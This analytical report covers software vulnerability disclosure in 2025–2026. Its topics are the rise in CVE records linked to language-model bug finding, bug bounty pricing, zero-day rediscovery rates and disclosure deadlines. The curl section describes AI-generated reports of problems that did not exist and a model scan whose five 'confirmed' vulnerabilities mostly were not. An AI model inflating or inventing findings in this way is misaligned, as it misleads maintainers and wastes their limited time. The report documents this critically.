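Lbath and colleagues, in a preprint not yet peer reviewed, count 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Google counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The two teams' counts differ somewhat, but both show that disclosures at least doubled.

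Only organisations authorised by the CVE programme can issue CVE records. Six of them account for two thirds of the rise: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. A change in how one or two of these six issue records could therefore noticeably change the total. But the number of records also rose in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest issuers.

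Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, found a similar surge when it counted only records from 21 well-known organisations, to keep out poor-quality submissions. These organisations published around 1,550 high- and critical-severity records in June and 2,500 in July. Before the Mythos announcement, the most they had published in a single month was about 490.

Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier. That number had grown at most 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as outside researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues conclude that code owners have gained most from discovery by language models so far. An owner can search the whole codebase and fix what it finds without persuading anyone else that a report is real.

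The records credit 10,326 distinct finders in the first ten months of 2026, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. Finders whom no earlier record had credited received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025, after three years of decline in their share. This is consistent with public and open-weight models letting less experienced people find vulnerabilities. But only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and the count treats each name as a separate finder, so an experienced finder who uses a new name is counted as a newcomer.

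### Why nobody can read off the AI share

The number of records crediting an AI system with finding the vulnerability rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 between January and October 2026. These records make up 2.4 to 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026, and their increase accounts for only about 4% of the overall rise.

The true share of vulnerabilities found with AI is almost certainly higher than the recorded share. Help Net Security notes that CVE records have no standard field for AI involvement, and a researcher who used a model can list only their own name. Cloud providers often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number, so those finds aren't counted. Asking vendors directly may not help either. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that Google did not respond when asked how many Chrome flaws AI had found and with which tool.

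It is also unclear what should count. A single label for the PHP2Shell discovery would hide either the researcher's part or the model's.

The timing of the rise suggests that AI is a cause, but the match is loose. Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos before the announcement on 7 April, so comparing the months before and after would put some of its finds in the wrong period. Epoch AI also suggests that part of the surge may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* points out that CVE counts were accelerating before AI, and that some sources have held steady or declined. But the earlier trend can't explain why vendors' records nearly tripled in a year, and language models fit both the size and the date of the jump better than any other proposed cause.

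The share of records that name an AI finder stayed nearly flat through 2026, while the monthly total almost quadrupled. If models caused most of that growth and finders kept crediting them at the same rate, the share should have risen. Perhaps people stopped mentioning the tool as it became ordinary, or vendors, who may have less reason to name one, found more of the vulnerabilities.

### The dispute over severity

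*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), from Google's threat group, examines whether AI finds more serious flaws. Half of the vulnerabilities that the group classed as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. The group also rated the risk of each flaw on its own scale, which differs from the standard severity score. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), 58% of the AI-found flaws were medium risk and 39% were low, while 28% of the others were medium and 69% were low. That leaves about 3% above medium in both groups.

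Lbath and colleagues used the standard severity score and compared AI-credited records only with other records from the same issuers. The share rated Critical or High was about the same in both groups.

The choice of targets could reconcile these results. Suppose 60% of flaws in firewalls and 20% of flaws in website plug-ins are serious, whoever finds them. If AI users spend 80% of their effort on firewalls and everyone else spends 20%, with the rest going to plug-ins, then 52% of the AI-found flaws will be serious, compared with 28% of the others, because of the targets alone. Google thinks a similar difference in targets largely explains its figures, because research teams point their agents at critical infrastructure. Publicity could add to the effect if companies are more likely to credit their AI system when the flaw is impressive.

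On this reading, AI-found flaws are more often serious because of where people look, and there is no sign that models find worse flaws than people do in the same code. The second conclusion is less certain than it seems, because most AI finds carry no label and are counted in the comparison group, which makes the two groups look more alike. The share of all records rated Critical or High rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, and the rise also appears when comparing records from the same issuers and for the same types of vulnerability. If unlabelled AI finds caused that increase, a comparison of labelled and unlabelled records would not show their effect.

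## Bug bounties and what vendors pay for reports

Many finders don't work for the company whose software they examine, so some vendors pay them for their reports. A bug bounty is a standing public offer to pay anyone who reports a vulnerability under the vendor's rules. The longest-running programme began at Netscape, which made an early web browser, and Mozilla still runs it for Firefox.

### From scope to payout

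Programmes differ in detail. Firefox's works roughly like this, according to Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* and the changes in Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026):

1. Mozilla publishes the scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw that qualify.
2. The finder reports a flaw with a simple test case, such as a web page that triggers an AddressSanitizer error. Mozilla has required this since March 2026.
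3. Mozilla checks that the flaw is real and new. It reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find a security bug, so an outsider who reports the same bug in that time may earn nothing.
4. A committee rates the severity with help from engineers who work on the affected code. Usually only the two highest ratings, high and critical, earn a reward.
5. The committee decides the amount, which is up to $20,000.

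The finder does all the work before learning whether it will earn anything. The vendor pays for successful searches and nothing for the rest.

### Why a finder might accept less than a broker offers

A vendor needs only enough evidence to fix the flaw, while a broker wants exclusive use of a reliable exploit that stays secret. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered up to $3 million for a Chrome zero-day in 2024. That is twelve times the $250,000 Google pays for a full Chrome exploit chain, which most finders don't have.

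Suppose someone finds a memory error in a browser, and the vendor would pay $10,000 for it. A broker would pay $500,000 for a chain that also escapes the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the browser handles web pages. Building the rest of the chain would take six months, with a one in ten chance of finishing before someone else reports the memory error. The broker's offer is then worth $50,000 on average. If the finder could earn $60,000 from other work in those six months, the bounty is the better deal. A specialist who already has a sandbox escape would do better selling to the broker.

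Finders also have reasons besides money to report a flaw rather than sell an exploit. A finder who reports a flaw can usually publish it and take credit, which helps them get a job. Selling an exploit can carry legal risk, and some people don't want to sell to a buyer who will use it against others.

### Bounties compared with staff

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox. The pay scales in the last row come from Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*.

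| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched vulnerabilities in advisories that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |
| Pay scale | $500 to $10,000 | flat $3,000 |

The study compares these costs with the cost of a developer on a browser security team, with a salary of $100,000 a year and another 50% in overheads, according to the passage quoted in Network Computing. Each programme therefore cost about as much as 1.3 developers. To match the programmes, each developer would have needed to find about 130 qualifying flaws a year in Chrome, or 50 in Firefox. Finifter and colleagues conclude that bounties were at least twice as cost-effective as hiring people to find the same flaws.

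The comparison probably makes bounties look like better value than they are. It counts the rewards but leaves out the staff time spent reading reports, including worthless ones. A security developer also does other work, such as fixing flaws and designing defences. Part of the saving comes from the hunters' unpaid time. Finifter and colleagues found that bounty hunting typically paid less than a full-time job and that most recipients had earned only one reward.

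Chrome paid bounties on 2.6 times as many flaws for about the same total. Infopackets credits the sliding scale of rewards, saying that the chance of a large reward attracts people even when the average is low. That is plausible, but the two browsers have different code and users, so comparing them can't show that the sliding scale caused the difference.

In a larger comparison of many companies' website programmes, Zhao and colleagues (2015) found that each extra $100 in expected reward was associated with about three more vulnerability reports a month, according to slides for *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*. The pattern held after they controlled for each website's popularity. But the regressions explained at most 40% of the variation between programmes, and companies that pay well may attract more reports for other reasons, such as answering faster.

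### Whether bounties reduce attacks

A report prevents an attack only if an attacker had found the same flaw or would have found it later. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) approaches this question by comparing three groups of Chromium and Firefox vulnerabilities: those found by outside hunters, those found by the vendors' own teams, and those exploited by attackers. (Chromium is the open-source code on which Chrome is built.)

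The three groups contained significantly different types of flaw. Hunters find flaws that the vendor's staff tend to miss, which is a point in favor of bounties. Less encouragingly, the flaws hunters find also differ in type from those attackers exploit. The study recommends paying more for the types that attackers are likely to exploit, and rewarding hunters for searching development releases.

But a successful bounty could produce the same gap. If hunters quickly remove one type of flaw, attackers have to use other types, so the exploited flaws will differ from the reported ones. We therefore can't tell from the study how many attacks the bounties prevented. That would require comparing similar products with and without a bounty, but vendors don't choose at random which products get one.

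### How Google changed its prices

Google paid over $17 million in bug bounties in 2025, the most in any year since its programme began in 2010, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The German news site heise reports in *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* that 747 people shared $17.1 million, compared with 660 people and $11.8 million in 2024. The average per person thus rose from about $17,900 to $22,900.

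Chrome accounted for $3.7 million of Google's 2025 bounty payments, Google Cloud for $3.57 million, and Android and Google's devices for $2.9 million, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. Google has paid $81.6 million since 2010, about a fifth of it in 2025, according to the same article. Mozilla has paid just over $4 million across all its bounties.

In 2026 Google raised its highest rewards and cut many smaller ones. The top Android reward went from $1 million to $1.5 million, according to HotHardware. It requires a persistent attack that takes over a Pixel phone's security chip without any action by the user. The reward for the same attack without persistence rose from $500,000 to $750,000.

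Chrome, by contrast, has cut some rewards to a tenth of what they were, SecurityWeek reports. After a surge in AI-driven submissions, Google also dropped its year-old bonuses for certain memory and code-execution flaws. It kept the $250,000 reward for a full exploit chain and pays the same amount for bypassing MiraclePtr, a Chrome defence against the misuse of freed memory.

Google still expects to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025. Because many individual rewards are now smaller, it must expect many more successful reports, more very large rewards, or both. The new prices favour flaws that automated tools struggle to detect. This is what one would expect if language models have made ordinary Chrome bugs easier to find but complete attacks on phones are still difficult.

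### curl ends its bounty

Few projects can adjust to a surge in reports by changing what they pay for them. curl, for example, has a small team and no company behind it, though its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that the software has about thirty billion installations.

Roughly 15% of the reports curl received in 2024 described real vulnerabilities. The share fell to about 5% in 2025, as people used language models to produce long, plausible reports of problems that did not exist. Such a report takes much longer to disprove than the few minutes it takes to generate. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

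Stenberg did not object to AI itself. By the time the bounty ended, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and the number of reports fell sharply. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wrote that the new platform might have put people off as much as the lack of rewards did. GitHub lacked features that the team wanted, such as a way to publish invalid reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

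Then the reports came back. By April 2026, curl was receiving them at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos*. Almost all showed signs of AI use. Only about 5% of reports had been real in 2025, so curl was now getting about six times as many valid reports, and it paid nothing for them.

Another 43% or so of reports in 2026 identified a bug that was not a security problem, so well over half of all reports described something worth fixing.

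Models' findings still tend to be overstated. In May someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl and sent Stenberg a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered. A later set of 45 findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner contained five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs.

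For a long time the real vulnerabilities were also minor. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) noted that curl had last published a high-severity flaw in October 2023. That changed in September 2026, when Luna Tong of Anthropic used the scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a machine uploading data to it. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst in a long time, though he thought a successful attack unlikely because it required so many conditions.

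Better reports did not make work easier for curl's maintainers, because checking each report and fixing the flaw takes time. In July, they accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. No company that depended on curl bought a contract to keep that access, according to Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*.

The bad reports might have dwindled even if curl had kept its bounty. Within about two months, the project ended the bounty, changed platform twice and started receiving reports from people with better models. When asked what the project had done to improve quality, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The case is better evidence that a well-known project can get plenty of valid reports without paying, at least while many people want to try out new tools or earn credit for a CVE.

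### Paying for cheap bugs

A common objection is that bounties mostly buy flaws that are cheap to find. Someone motivated by money will keep searching only while the reward, multiplied by the chance of earning it, exceeds the cost of the search. With a $20,000 reward and a one in four chance of being first, a search is worth at most $5,000 of effort. If a flaw takes $200,000 of expert time to find, nobody will look for it for that reward, though an intelligence agency might look for it for other reasons.

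Mozilla's experience supports the objection. Mozilla lengthened the period reserved for its own tools because duplicate reports had increased and some researchers were trying to report new bugs before those tools found them. Without that rule, Mozilla would be paying outsiders for flaws it was about to find itself.

Defenders of bounties can reply that the effort of finding a flaw depends on who is looking. An obscure image format may take one person months to learn, while another already knows it from work. Suppose one person in a hundred has the background to notice a particular flaw. Hiring one person gives a 1% chance of finding it, and keeping them on for years barely raises that chance unless they learn the relevant subject. If fifty people with independent backgrounds look, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A vendor can't hire fifty people for every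 component, but it can offer them all a reward. The finding that outside hunters and internal teams discover different types of flaw fits this account.

Flaws that are easy to find are also worth removing, because attackers can find them easily too. The objection is therefore a weak argument for abolishing bounties, but a strong one for not paying much for flaws that the vendor's own tools would catch. Language models have strengthened the objection by giving many people similar abilities. Fifty people who run the same model on the same code produce more duplicate reports than fifty people who each read the code themselves.

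Google's new prices follow this reasoning, but a finder who gets a tenth of the old reward for a Chrome flaw has less reason to report it and more reason to keep it for an exploit chain. The unpaid reports to curl offer only limited reassurance, because few of those flaws were serious enough to interest a broker.

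## How long zero-days stay secret and how often they are found twice

Anyone who keeps a flaw secret risks someone else reporting it. This risk is hard to estimate because people who hold zero-days seldom let outsiders count them. In 2017 two research teams published estimates, one based on a private collection of exploits and the other on public bug records. The estimate from public records was about twice as high.

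### A private stockpile

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) is a study of 207 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart, who work for the non-profit research organisation RAND Corporation, call the group BUSBY. The Intercept describes it as a company that sells exploits to governments and other customers. BUSBY withheld another 20 to 30 recent exploits because it considered them too sensitive.

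Ablon and Bogart checked what had become of the flaws behind each exploit by March 2016:

| Status | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software the vendor maintains | 66 |
| Still secret, in software the vendor has abandoned | 13 |
| Found by someone else and covered by a security advisory or patch | 69 |
| Described in public by someone else, without an advisory or patch | 6 |
| Published by BUSBY itself | 8 |
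| Removed by the vendor while rewriting code, apparently without noticing the flaw | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

BUSBY took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding an exploitable flaw. About 71% of the exploits took a month or less, though one took 955 days. A skilled team that loses an exploit can therefore replace it fairly quickly if it knows of another suitable flaw.

### How RAND calculated the life expectancy

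For this calculation, Ablon and Bogart used 127 exploits with a known discovery date that were either still secret or had become public through someone else. About half were still secret when the study ended, so nobody knew how long they would stay that way.

Suppose a study tracks four exploits. One becomes public after one year and another after three. The other two are still secret when the study ends, two and four years after their discovery. Averaging the two known lifetimes gives two years, which is too short because it leaves out the two that were still secret.

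The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, accounts for exploits that are still secret when observation ends. Each time an exploit becomes public, the method multiplies the estimated probability of staying secret by the share of exploits under observation that remain secret. When the first of the four exploits becomes public, three remain secret, so the probability is 75%. By the third year, one of those three is no longer under observation. When the second exploit becomes public, one of the two still under observation remains secret, so the probability falls to 75% × 50% = 37.5%.

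In the real data, a quarter of the exploits had become public after 1.51 years, half after 5.07 years and three quarters after 9.53 years. The curve never reaches zero, so it doesn't give a mean life. To estimate one, Ablon and Bogart assumed that a secret exploit has the same chance of becoming public each year, however old it is. The mean life is then the total time under observation divided by the number of exploits that became public. In the example that is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/2 = 5 years. For the 127 exploits it is 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

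That figure probably slightly underestimates how long others take to find a flaw. It leaves out 21 exploits that vendors removed by accident, and with them the time those exploits had stayed secret without anyone else discovering the flaws. The calculation also excludes seven exploits built on flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders, because they had no recorded discovery date. Those lasted only 1.4 years on average, so this smaller omission raises the figure.

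Ablon and Bogart also looked at whether an exploit's lifespan depended on the type of flaw, the operating system, the type of attack or whether the source code was open. None of these made a statistically significant difference, but with so few exploits, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

### Why the collision rate is lower than the life expectancy implies

A constant risk and a mean life of 6.9 years imply that 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%, of secret exploits become public each year. Yet the study's most quoted figure is a collision rate of 5.7% a year. It comes from a different calculation:

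1. Take the stock of exploits in a given year.
2. Work out what share had become public by the end of that year.
3. Remove those exploits and repeat for the next year.
4. Take the median of the yearly shares.

The stock in step 1 includes exploits that the survival analysis left out, such as those in rewritten code. These increase the total but not the number of discoveries. The median also gives little weight to bad years. If a stockpile loses 0%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 30% in five years, the median loss is 5% but the mean is 10.4%. BUSBY's losses were uneven too, with a median of 5.76% and a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.

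The median was 0.87% for 90-day periods. For 30-day periods it was zero because no exploit became public in most months, but that doesn't mean the monthly risk was zero. Over all 14 years as a single period, the figure was 40%, which appears to include the eight flaws that BUSBY published itself. Without them it would be 36%.

So 5.7% describes the stockpile's losses in a typical year, and it probably understates the average yearly risk to an exploit.

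### Rediscovery in public bug records

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, asked how often two parties report the same flaw to a vendor before the patch comes out. They used records of high- and critical-severity flaws, and for OpenSSL medium-severity ones as well. The revised version of their paper gives these results:

| Software | Flaws | Flaws reported more than once | Rate |
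|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The first version, published in July 2017, contained a serious error. It counted 468 duplicates among 3,397 Chromium records, or 13.8%. The security blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) checked those records and found that most came from Google's fuzzing system, which had reported the same bug repeatedly. The blog's author accepted only the duplicates with CVE numbers, about 45, and put the rate at 1.3%.

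Herr and Schneier admitted the mistake within days in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017). They also withdrew a suggestion in the original abstract by Herr and colleagues that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That estimate rested on a guess about the stockpile held by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

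For the revision, the team checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only flaws in the stable release that had two different reporters. The first recount gave 6 to 9%, and the final one gave 10.8%.

The blog's 1.3% is almost certainly too low. It is the number of duplicates with a CVE number divided by all records, including those without one, and a flaw can be found twice independently without getting a number. Herr and colleagues cite a Chrome flaw with no CVE that two people reported ten days apart. The revision left at least one objection unresolved, because it still counts Google's fuzzers as one of the two parties when an outsider reports the same bug. Herr and colleagues defend this by arguing that attackers can run fuzzers too.

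Their method also misses some rediscoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The sample includes so few OpenSSL flaws that counting Heartbleed as a rediscovery would raise OpenSSL's rediscovery rate to about 5%.

### Why the estimates disagree

Lbath and colleagues report that Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) found zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. That is far shorter than RAND's 6.9 years, but the two periods start at different points. RAND counts from when BUSBY finds the flaw, and Bilge and Dumitraş count from when attacks begin, so only RAND's figure includes the years an exploit may sit unused. The 312-day average also leaves out zero-days that nobody ever disclosed.

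| | Flaws studied | Period covered | What counts as the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Flaws that a private group chose for exploits | From the group's discovery, over up to 14 years | Someone else makes the flaw public |
| Herr and colleagues | Serious flaws that someone reported to a vendor | From the first report to the public patch | A second party reports the flaw |
| Bilge and Dumitraş | Zero-days that attackers used | From the first attack | Disclosure |

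The kind of flaw probably matters most. BUSBY chose flaws that were useful in attacks, while vendors receive reports of many flaws that are easier to find. Figures that Herr and colleagues obtained from the bounty platform Bugcrowd are consistent with this. Bounty hunters found 17% of the most severe flaws more than once, compared with 28% of flaws one severity level lower.

The rate of duplicate discovery also depends on the period counted. Most duplicates in public records arrive early, perhaps because two bug hunters are following the same news or trying the same new tool. Among Chrome flaws, 6.9% had a second report within a month and only 10.2% within a year. Counting stops when the vendor patches the flaw, so a slow vendor gets more duplicates than a fast one.

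The teams also differ on when to count two bugs as the same. Bug trackers merge reports that seem to share a cause. CyberSecPolitics points out that one CVE number can cover several bugs, so reports of different bugs can look like a collision. Some of BUSBY's exploits combine several flaws, and Ablon and Bogart count such an exploit as dead once any of those flaws becomes public.

### What a few percentage points add up to

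If a share r of secret flaws is rediscovered each year, the share rediscovered within n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ:

| Yearly rate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's collision rate) | 6% | 25% | 44% |
| 13.5% (implied by RAND's mean life) | 14% | 52% | 77% |
| 15% (within the range for public bug records) | 15% | 56% | 80% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because Herr and colleagues stop counting when the patch appears. Their data can't show whether the risk stays that high for a flaw that nobody reports. The second row fits the BUSBY data better than the first row does, since half of the exploits in the survival analysis had become public after about five years.

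### Whether a government should keep a flaw

Governments use zero-days for spying and law enforcement, but their own citizens run the same vulnerable software. U.S. agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or disclose it. The government has long said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it finds or buys. According to The Intercept, Jason Healey of Columbia University and his students estimated its stock of undisclosed flaws at between two dozen and 225.

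If a government keeps 50 flaws secret for five years, others will find about 13 of them at a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, and about 28 at 15%. If keeping a flaw secret for a year is worth V, and an enemy's discovery of it would do the public harm equal to L, secrecy is worthwhile only while V is greater than r × L, where r is the yearly rediscovery rate. The break-even value of L is about 18 times V at 5.7% and about 7 times V at 15%. The rate therefore matters, but a government's estimate of L could easily be wrong by more than the difference between those two values.

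Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, read RAND's low rate as a sign that the US process might be working well even if it disclosed very little. But Ari Schwartz, a former White House official who took part in the process, told The Intercept that even a one in ten chance of rediscovery was enough to justify disclosure. Herr argued in CyberScoop that if the rate is as high as his team found, governments should keep fewer flaws or examine them more strictly.

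Disclosure, like a bounty report, helps only if a rival has the same flaw or would later have found it. Ablon and Bogart give two possible reasons for a low collision rate, and both favour keeping flaws secret. If software contains many flaws, disclosing one leaves the rival many others to exploit, and BUSBY's median of 22 days suggests that a new exploit wouldn't take long. If flaws are scarce but very hard to find, the rival probably doesn't have this one. The case for disclosure is that rediscovery may be harmful enough to justify disclosing a flaw even when rediscovery is unlikely.

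Healey objected that RAND had measured the wrong overlap, because it counted only flaws that became public, while a government worries about flaws that rival spies and criminals hold in secret. He also said that bounty hunters and people who build attacks tend to look for different kinds of flaws. If so, two secret stockpiles could overlap more with each other than with public reports. But Clary notes that rival intelligence agencies may search very different software, which would make the overlap smaller, though nobody outside those agencies can check.

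A thief can also take an entire stockpile of zero-days without rediscovering any of them. A group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, and the WannaCry worm used one of the leaked flaws. Herr and colleagues note that of five serious flaws in the leak, outsiders had already found and patched one. They warn against reading this as a 20% rediscovery rate, because nobody knows what share of the agency's stockpile leaked.

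### Whether shared AI tools raise rediscovery

All these estimates predate the use of language models to find flaws. In May 2026 the Linux kernel project told people who find a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public. Its security team had repeatedly seen several researchers report such a bug at once, often on the same day. The project still asks finders not to publish the code that triggers the bug, because it could help attackers.

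Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. He wrote that people were finding the same things with the same tools, and that some of the bugs had been fixed a month earlier. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to give up embargoes for anything found with a language model, and adds that other maintainers seem to agree, including those of three widely used DNS servers. The first PHP2Shell flaw also drew duplicate reports, with three in thirteen days.

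The accounts from people who read the reports are consistent, but none gives a rate. To get a figure comparable with the 12.7% in public bug records, someone would have to count how many AI-found flaws were independently reported a second time before the patch. Maintainers are also likely to remember the fifth copy of a report better than a flaw that only one person reported. And Herr and colleagues' method wouldn't count a report of a bug that developers had fixed a month earlier as a rediscovery.

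More finders would produce more duplicates even if they all worked independently. Suppose each finder has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw. With ten finders, about 4% of the flaws found would be found at least twice, and with fifty, about 23% would be. Lbath and colleagues counted 2.6 times as many named finders in 2026 as a year earlier, so some of the duplication may come from the increase in finders alone. Shared tools add to it, though an AI model doesn't always find the same flaws from one run to the next.

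Fuzzing may explain some rediscoveries. Android had the highest rediscovery rate in Herr and colleagues' data, 21.9%. CyberSecPolitics found that almost all the Android rediscoveries it examined were in one media library, Stagefright, and attributed them to fuzzers. Researchers had publicised serious flaws in that library in 2015, which may have led many people to run similar tools on the same code.

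If language models have the same effect more widely, RAND's figures are a poor guide to the risk of keeping a flaw secret today, at least when a model that anyone can download can find it. A government could run the available models on the code before deciding whether to keep the flaw secret. If they missed the flaw, that would be some reassurance, but a model released a few months later might still find it.

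## Disclosure deadlines, repair capacity and fixes that fail

The longer a vendor takes to fix a flaw, the more time attackers have to find it themselves. Many finders therefore set a disclosure deadline, usually 90 days, after which they publish the flaw whether or not a patch is ready. PHP's developers took 71 days to patch PHP2Shell.

### How deadlines work

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has the best-known deadline. It gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor does, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people have time to install the patch. Otherwise, the team publishes on day 90. A vendor that commits to a patch within the following 14 days can get a grace period, but its users may then have less time to install the patch.

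| Patch released | Details published | Time to install before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Day 40 | Day 70 | 30 days |
| Day 88 | Day 118 | 30 days |
| Day 100, in the grace period | Day 120 | 20 days |
| Day 110, too late for a grace period | Day 90 | none |

For a flaw that attackers are already using, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows only seven days, plus three days' grace.

Vendors usually meet these deadlines. Of 1,927 flaws that fell under the rules between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more in the grace period. The team published the other 60, or about 3%, without a patch. It rarely makes exceptions, though it allowed 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

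The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from independent researchers, as a broker does, but reports them to the vendor. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, but if a vendor ignores repeated messages, the programme may publish after 15 business days. The programme belongs to the security firm TrendAI, whose customers may get protective filters as soon as the vendor gets the report.

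A patch can also be delayed on its way to users. A phone chip company may fix its driver in a month, but phone makers then have to build the fix into their own updates. Willis (2025), who works for Project Zero, calls this delay the upstream patch gap. To shorten it, the team began a trial in July 2025 in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The notice gives the vendor, product and deadline, but no technical details. A phone maker can then ask the chip company about the fix. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed reports sent to Apple four days earlier.

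Such notices could help attackers when the project is small. The commenter woodruffw pointed out in the discussion thread *Project Zero* (2025) that a stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could be security fixes. An attacker who knows that a fix is coming needs to check only those. Willis answers that the notice contains nothing that would materially help someone find the flaw. That is convincing for a product as large as macOS, but less so for a small library.

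Finders could instead tell the phone makers privately, under embargo. Project Zero generally refuses because it has seen embargoes leak and slow down releases. The PHP2Shell embargo leaked too.

### Whether deadlines make vendors act

For over a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some vulnerabilities were never fixed.

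Vendors have become faster under deadlines. In 2021 they took an average of 52 days to fix flaws reported by Project Zero, down from about 80 three years earlier, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Vendors are Fixing Security Flaws Faster*. *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* (Gorenc, 2022) says the Zero Day Initiative's cut in its deadline from 180 days to 120 helped reduce the time to fix. But Project Zero and the Zero Day Initiative are both defending their own policies, and before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of a deadline from that of other changes, such as more frequent software releases.

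Outside evidence is older and less direct. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. They measured the effect of publication, while a deadline works mainly through the threat of publication. But The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-examined their data, cast doubt on whether publicity speeds up patches.

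Part of the gain may come from vendors delaying work on other finders' reports. Project Zero understands that some vendors handle its reports before those without a deadline. If every finder set a deadline, a vendor with the same staff could no longer put all of those reports first.

The main objection to deadlines is that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that it usually publishes only one part of an exploit chain, and that anyone able to build the rest could have found or obtained another flaw anyway. This reply depends on the rest of the chain being hard to build, and language models are making that easier.

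### Time from report to fix

Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories to see whether repairs had slowed down. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors typically met the 120-day deadline in 2026, even with more than twice as many CVE records as a year earlier. The latest quarter has a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, so the increase could be chance or the start of a slowdown.

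The steady median is only partly reassuring, because it excludes flaws that vendors never fixed and none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. Vendors may be keeping up with reports from the Zero Day Initiative while a backlog of other reports grows.

The deadline may also explain why the median is so close to 120 days, since a vendor that has four months has little reason to finish in two. Project Zero's shorter average under a shorter deadline fits this explanation, though the two programmes report different flaws to different vendors.

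Chrome's developers have become slightly faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The median time to a fix was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that named an AI system as the finder took only 16 to 26 days, perhaps because they came with better proofs or described simpler flaws.

### Which reports get fixed

The share of reports that developers fix varies much more than the time they take. Lbath and colleagues collected these counts:

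| Source of the reports | Route to the developers | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
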